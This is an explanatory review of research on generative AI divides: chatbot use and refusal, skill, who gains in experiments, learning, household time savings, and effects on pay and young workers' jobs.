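Sally Wyatt's distinction between people who are excluded from the internet and people who resist it applies to chatbots too. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, 373 of whom did not use chatbots. About 40% of these non-users didn't know that chatbots existed or couldn't use them, and 70% of that group said help with understanding and using them might change this. The other 60% preferred not to use chatbots or saw no point in them. Nearly a third of this second group had no interest in ever starting.

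People volunteered for this survey online, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. Lack of skill is therefore probably a more common reason in the country as a whole than among the respondents.

In the American survey that Ford and Ford analysed, 32% of non-users who gave a clear answer said they had actively opted out of AI. Women were more likely to have done so and members of ethnic minorities less likely, but age and income made little difference. Deliberate refusal therefore doesn't seem to explain why poorer and older Americans use AI less.

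Refusing to use generative AI may also be sensible. Savoldi and colleagues cite American evidence that chatbots are good at what their current users want, such as writing and coding, but less helpful with care planning and household tasks, which matter more to non-users. If developers mainly improve what existing users ask for, non-users will have even less reason to start.

### Experience, training and tested skill

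The strongest positive predictor of chatbot use in the Italian survey was experience with older language technologies. Savoldi and colleagues asked about machine translation, voice assistants, writing aids, automatic transcription and text-to-speech. Each additional technology a person had used multiplied the odds of using a chatbot by 1.86, so three more would multiply them by about 6.4. This fits van Dijk's view that people who are ahead with one technology have an advantage with the next.

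But earlier experience accounts for little of the education gap. Graduates' odds of using a chatbot were 1.72 times those of non-graduates before Savoldi and colleagues adjusted for earlier experience, and 1.63 times afterwards. A general liking for gadgets could also explain why the same people use voice assistants and chatbots.

Chatbot users with some training in AI used chatbots more often to learn, create content and find ideas, but not to look up facts or pass the time. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that training encourages more capital-enhancing use. Wanting to use AI for work may also lead people to training, because the study counted online tutorials, which people with that motivation are more likely to watch. Similarly, Ford and Ford found in the American data that users with a bachelor's degree used AI for about a fifth more purposes than similar users who had not been to college.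 Income made little difference among users.

None of this measures how well people use a chatbot. Surveys usually ask people to rate their own skill. *Who Did AI Leave Behind?* (Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta, 2026) surveyed about 500 Croatians this way. About 42% disagreed that they knew enough about AI tools, and 26% said they would struggle to master them without help. Frequent users felt most knowledgeable, which may be because practice improved their skills or because confident people use AI more.

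Self-ratings of how well people judge a chatbot's answers are especially doubtful, because people don't know about the mistakes they have missed. In the Italian survey, 39.5% of users said they had come across errors or bias in a chatbot's answers, and another 24.3% weren't sure. Users aged 65 or over rated themselves worst at recognising errors, yet older users relied on chatbots to look up information more than younger users did.

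There is little evidence from observing how people use generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) with 514 Norwegian university students, in which women were less proficient than men at writing prompts, the instructions people give a chatbot. Because all the participants were at university, the result doesn't show how well people with little education would write prompts.

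Ford and Ford describe a study by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy (2025) that collected 6,482 real prompts from American and British adults. People of higher socio-economic status asked for more help with writing, coding and data analysis, and their prompts were shorter and more abstract. Ford and Ford take this style as a sign of greater skill, which is questionable because a longer prompt with the relevant details may well get a better answer. Rosa, for example, would certainly get a better answer if she mentioned both of her employers.

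Evidence from programming suggests that knowledge of the subject may matter more than willingness to use AI. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* cites research in scientific computing which found that less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt AI but suffered more from relying on code they had not checked properly.

A better test would set everyone the same tasks, as Hargittai did in 2001. Researchers could give each person the same chatbot, plant mistakes in some of its answers and score the final result. With agents, researchers could check whether people notice a wrong action in time to stop it. Without such tests, the claim that less educated people are worse at using AI rests mostly on how they rate themselves and what they use it for.

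### Less knowledge and more interest

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were typically more interested in using it. This pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. The researchers measured what people knew about AI, not how much they thought they knew, and asked how interested they were in having AI do things for them. The finding is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing about AI made people want to use it.

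The reason was that they were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, not that they thought it was more capable or more ethical. By this account, a person who understands how a chatbot produces a poem is less impressed by it.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that ignorance keeps people away from AI, but it is compatible with the gaps in use. Someone can be keen on a chatbot without having a job where it helps or an employer who pays for it. Knowledge of AI is also different from education in general. The finding suggests that people who know little about AI may trust it too readily as well as use it too little.

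It also complicates the case for training. Ma and colleagues simulated practice, which showed users what ChatGPT could do for them. Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing. After a course on how AI works, Rosa might use a chatbot less often but check its answers more carefully, and researchers who only counted users would conclude that the divide had widened.

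## Who gains from using generative AI

Counting users doesn't show who benefits from using AI. The third premise, that the gains go mainly to people who were already ahead, could refer to the gap between people who do the same task with the same tool, or to the gap across society, where people do different work and many don't use AI at all. AI can narrow the first gap while widening the second.

### Experiments in which weaker performers gained most

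In the best-known early experiments, AI helped weaker workers more. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set writing tasks for 453 college-educated professionals and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. People who initially wrote less well improved most, so the gap between workers shrank.

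Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. In the version published in 2025, which covers 5,172 agents, the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Engineers had trained the assistant on the conversations of successful agents, so it passed their methods on to beginners.

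Both studies used models that are now far behind the best ones, but later research found the same pattern. In an experiment published in November 2025, the 170 students in the final sample wrote one essay with AI and one without (data from Forster, Kee and Li, 2025, *Data for the project "From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion"*). All the students benefited, weaker writers gained most, and there was no evidence that better writers used AI in more sophisticated ways.

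Comparing a student's essays with and without AI can exaggerate how much weak writers gain from using it. A student classed as weak because her essay without AI went badly may have been having a bad day, and might have written a better essay next time even without AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by information collected beforehand, such as their education.

### The education gap on one task

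Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an experiment with 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, and the more educated group had completed over half of one. Participants got an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Some randomly chosen participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

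Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. Scores with AI still varied widely, so the gap did not shrink just because everyone was getting full marks.

The chat records also provide some of the evidence about skill that surveys lack. Both groups got a lot of help from the assistant. More educated people used it somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts, but less educated people still gained more from it on this task.

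The experiment left out the people at the greatest disadvantage. Participants needed a personal computer and a high-school diploma, so someone like Rosa, who left school at fifteen and has only a phone, could not have taken part.

### How AI can narrow one gap and widen another

The table uses the Argentine results to illustrate what could happen if more educated people are also more likely to use AI. A score of zero is the less educated group's average without AI. The example assumes that everyone who uses AI gains as much as the average person in their group did in the experiment, and that users and non-users in each group would score the same without AI.

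| Who uses AI | Less educated average | More educated average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% of the less educated, 60% of the more educated | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 67% of the less educated, 100% of the more educated | 0.83 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| Everyone | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the gap between AI users in the two groups is only 0.14, but the gap between the groups as a whole has grown from 0.55 to 0.68. It grew because twice as many of the more educated people use AI, which outweighs their smaller gain from using it.

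The gap widens when the more educated group's rate of use is more than about 1.5 times the less educated group's (1.242 divided by 0.834). In the American survey from November 2025, the most educated group's rate was about 1.6 times the least educated group's for personal use and about 1.9 times for work. In the European survey, it was about 2.2 times.

The widening is temporary if less educated people catch up in using AI, but it could last if their use levels off below that of more educated people. These numbers come from a single task, though, and on other tasks weaker performers have gained less from AI than stronger ones, or even done worse with it.

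### Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including fast-food outlets, poultry farms and internet shops. They gave a random half an AI adviser on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five pieces of advice. The others got a standard business guide.

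On average, the AI adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profits. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, it lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.03), equivalent to a drop of nearly 10% in revenue or profit. Among the rest, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. The evidence of benefit is weaker than the evidence of harm because its confidence interval includes zero.

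In a 2024 draft, the researchers thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes instead that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers report that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One stronger owner, who ran a car wash, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

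Sensible-sounding advice can be costly for a business with thin margins. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she follows advice to cut the price to 90, her profit on each sale halves, so she has to sell twice as many to earn what she did before.

These results fit the claim that technology amplifies existing ability, but they are not evidence about rich and poor people in general. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree. The "weak" participants were those with struggling businesses, whereas the disadvantaged group in Argentina had less education.

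### Why the task matters

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, compares studies in which gaps between users narrowed with studies in which they widened. Gaps narrowed when the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or when its output was reliably good, and widened when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. The AI assistant for support agents gave tested answers to familiar problems, while the AI adviser for Kenyan business owners gave a list of possibilities and little help in choosing among them.

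An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at one firm supports this. Cruces and colleagues report that, on tasks the model could do well, AI improved the work of weaker consultants by about 43% and that of stronger ones by 17%. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

By this reasoning, AI should help Rosa a good deal when she asks which document counts as proof of income, because that question has a correct answer and the housing office will accept it no matter who found it. If she asks whether to leave her employer and find private clients, no correct answer exists, and she has to judge the advice herself.

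Who gains also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jia and colleagues at a telemarketing company, where AI handled the routine first stage of finding likely customers and people did the persuading. The best agents benefited because they could concentrate on difficult customers. Weaker agents lost the easy part of their work and wished for standard answers to give. AI had taken over the stage that needed the least skill, whereas the customer-support assistant helped beginners with the part they found hard.

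Experienced people may also gain more in everyday work than in experiments. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more. They also cite Daniotti and colleagues (2026), who used records of more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among the experienced. This may be because professional programming includes deciding what to build and checking whether it works, and experience helps with both.

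Results from older AI models may not hold for better ones. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who can do each task themselves or hand it to a machine. In this model, inequality often falls and then rises as the machine improves.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Ann scores 8 for writing and 4 for judgement, and Ben scores 4 and 6, so their totals are 12 and 10. An AI that writes at level 6 helps only Ben, and both now have 12. A better AI that writes at level 9 helps both, which gives Ann 13 and Ben 15. Ben is now ahead because they differ only in judgement. If judgement matters most once AI can write, people with good judgement will gain, and they may not be the people who are ahead now.

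In an experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill in getting answers from the AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while college grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results less unequal, so better materials may partly make up for a lack of skill.

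### Learning with AI

A person can do a task better with AI and learn nothing from it, so Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same business problem. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, keeping a small part of their gain. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did well afterwards only if they had also worked at it themselves. The follow-up came immediately, so it measured people's understanding of one problem rather than a lasting skill.

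In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only 68% of the students who were allowed to use AI used it, so the average effect on users was probably larger.

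How long the benefits lasted varied with how students used AI. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things to them, and their gains in test scores lasted. About a third had it write for them. Their essays were better while they had AI, but that advantage disappeared when they later wrote alone. Contractor and Reyes reach the same conclusion in their October 2026 version. But the students chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

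Students with better grades and admission-test scores tended to gain more, the opposite of the pattern in the early workplace experiments. All the students attended Middlebury, a selective college, so even the weakest were probably strong by national standards.

Other experiments found that AI harmed learning. In one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Contractor and Reyes, software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 learned less, because they could get answers without working through the problems. They also tested a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. If better-off families supervise their children's use of AI more closely, gaps in learning could widen even if every child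 has the same chatbot, but these experiments did not test whether this happens.

### AI at home and the time it saves

No test score or sales figure measures what most people gain from using AI outside work and school. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied this use through the browsing records of over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The records cover home computers but not phones, so they miss people who, like Rosa, go online by phone.

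By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on these computers. In a year, the share had grown from 7.1% to 13.3% among low-income households and from 12.0% to 20.3% among high-income ones. The gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, and Blank and colleagues describe the divide as widening, but the ratio of the high-income rate to the low-income rate fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

The researchers inferred what people used ChatGPT for from the other sites they visited within the same half-hour. Sites for "productive" purposes, such as studying, job hunting and managing money, took up 80.1% of the browsing time, about 25 percentage points more than for similar households that never used ChatGPT. This gap is hard to interpret because all time on Google's search engine counts as productive, and Google apparently accounts for about 16 of the 25 points. Some of those searches may have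 been for things like celebrity gossip, or for ChatGPT itself.

Blank and colleagues then estimated how using ChatGPT changed people's browsing. Households that chose to use it may have differed from others in many ways, so the researchers relied on each household's browsing in 2021. Households that had spent more time on sites ChatGPT could partly replace, such as study aids and job boards, were more likely to take it up later. The researchers compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in these households and in others of similar age, income and location.

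They estimate that ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by 31 percentage points, with no clear change in the time spent on productive sites. They conclude that people did their chores more efficiently and used the time saved for leisure. In comments published by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, Blank notes that people don't seem to be using the extra time to learn new skills. More free time is still a benefit, even if people don't put it to capital-enhancing use.

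The idea that saved time went to leisure needs qualifying, because productive browsing did not fall. The extra leisure browsing must therefore have replaced time away from the computer or on another device. The efficiency gain is inferred from a model. People who spend more time online normally spend more time on productive sites too. These households did not, which under the model's assumptions implies that they got 76% to 176% more done per minute.

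That range leaves out much of the uncertainty. The paper's figures imply that the true effect on productive time could be anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds to almost a tripling. These households may also have changed in other ways. For example, a child in a family that used study sites heavily in 2021 might have finished school by 2024 and had more time for games. The researchers found no difference in trends before ChatGPT came out, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

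If ChatGPT does save people this much effort, those who use it less will benefit less. In Stanford University's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits*, Blank says that more equal take-up would spread the gains more evenly.

Whether employees keep the time they save with generative AI depends partly on whether their employer notices. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and found that 51.8% used generative AI for work. The technology reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, because they mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. An office worker can do this more easily than a cleaner whose company assigns her a fixed number of rooms.

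### From better work to better pay

Someone who works better with AI will not necessarily earn more. Zhang made this point about her own experiment in MIT Department of Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, saying that AI might raise the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot.

The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps — But Does That Mean It Reduces Inequality?*, gives several reasons why experiments cannot settle whether AI reduces inequality. Everyone in them does the same task, but people in the economy do different jobs. If AI makes a lawyer far more productive and hardly affects a cleaner, the pay gap between them could grow, much as broadband favoured skilled workers in Norway. Experiments that give workers a tool also cannot show what happens when a firm decides it no longer needs those workers.

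Lichtinger also argues that AI could reduce inequality by lowering the expertise that a job requires, so that more people can do it. Rosa might be able to handle an office's letters with AI that corrects her writing and explains unfamiliar terms. Her pay would rise if she got such a job, but existing clerks would face more competition, which could hold their pay down. In his research with Seyed Hosseini, the predicted gains in productivity tend to widen pay gaps, while easier entry into occupations tends to narrow them. It is not yet known which effect is stronger.

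Employers may also change how they hire. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a paper on American college admissions, notes that a chatbot can serve as a writing tutor but may make applicants' essays more alike, so readers learn less from them. If employers stop trusting cover letters for the same reason, they may give more weight to work experience or personal recommendations. Applicants who had only just caught up in writing would then gain little from it.

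### Young workers in exposed jobs

People can also lose out when others use AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, and software development and customer service rank high.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and there was no comparable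 difference in base pay.

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from years of practice, and new graduates have mostly the first kind.

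AI may not be the cause of all this. Economists at Google, for example, blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). That explanation looks weak, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. Education is a more serious difficulty. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

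If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, the pattern differs from the usual digital divide, because some of the people losing out are ahead in both access and education. Young people are the most likely to use chatbots, and exposed jobs are more likely than others to require a degree. However, there was a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Beginners can gain the most from AI in an experiment and still lose jobs because of it. If a new support agent can solve 34% more problems an hour, a company with the same number of problems to solve needs about 25% fewer hours from beginners. The company might instead lower its prices, attract more customers and hire as many people as before, or it might replace experienced agents with lower-paid beginners who use AI. Rosa's niece could be very good with a chatbot and still find that the call centre isn't hiring. She would also miss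 out on the years of practice that seem to protect older workers.
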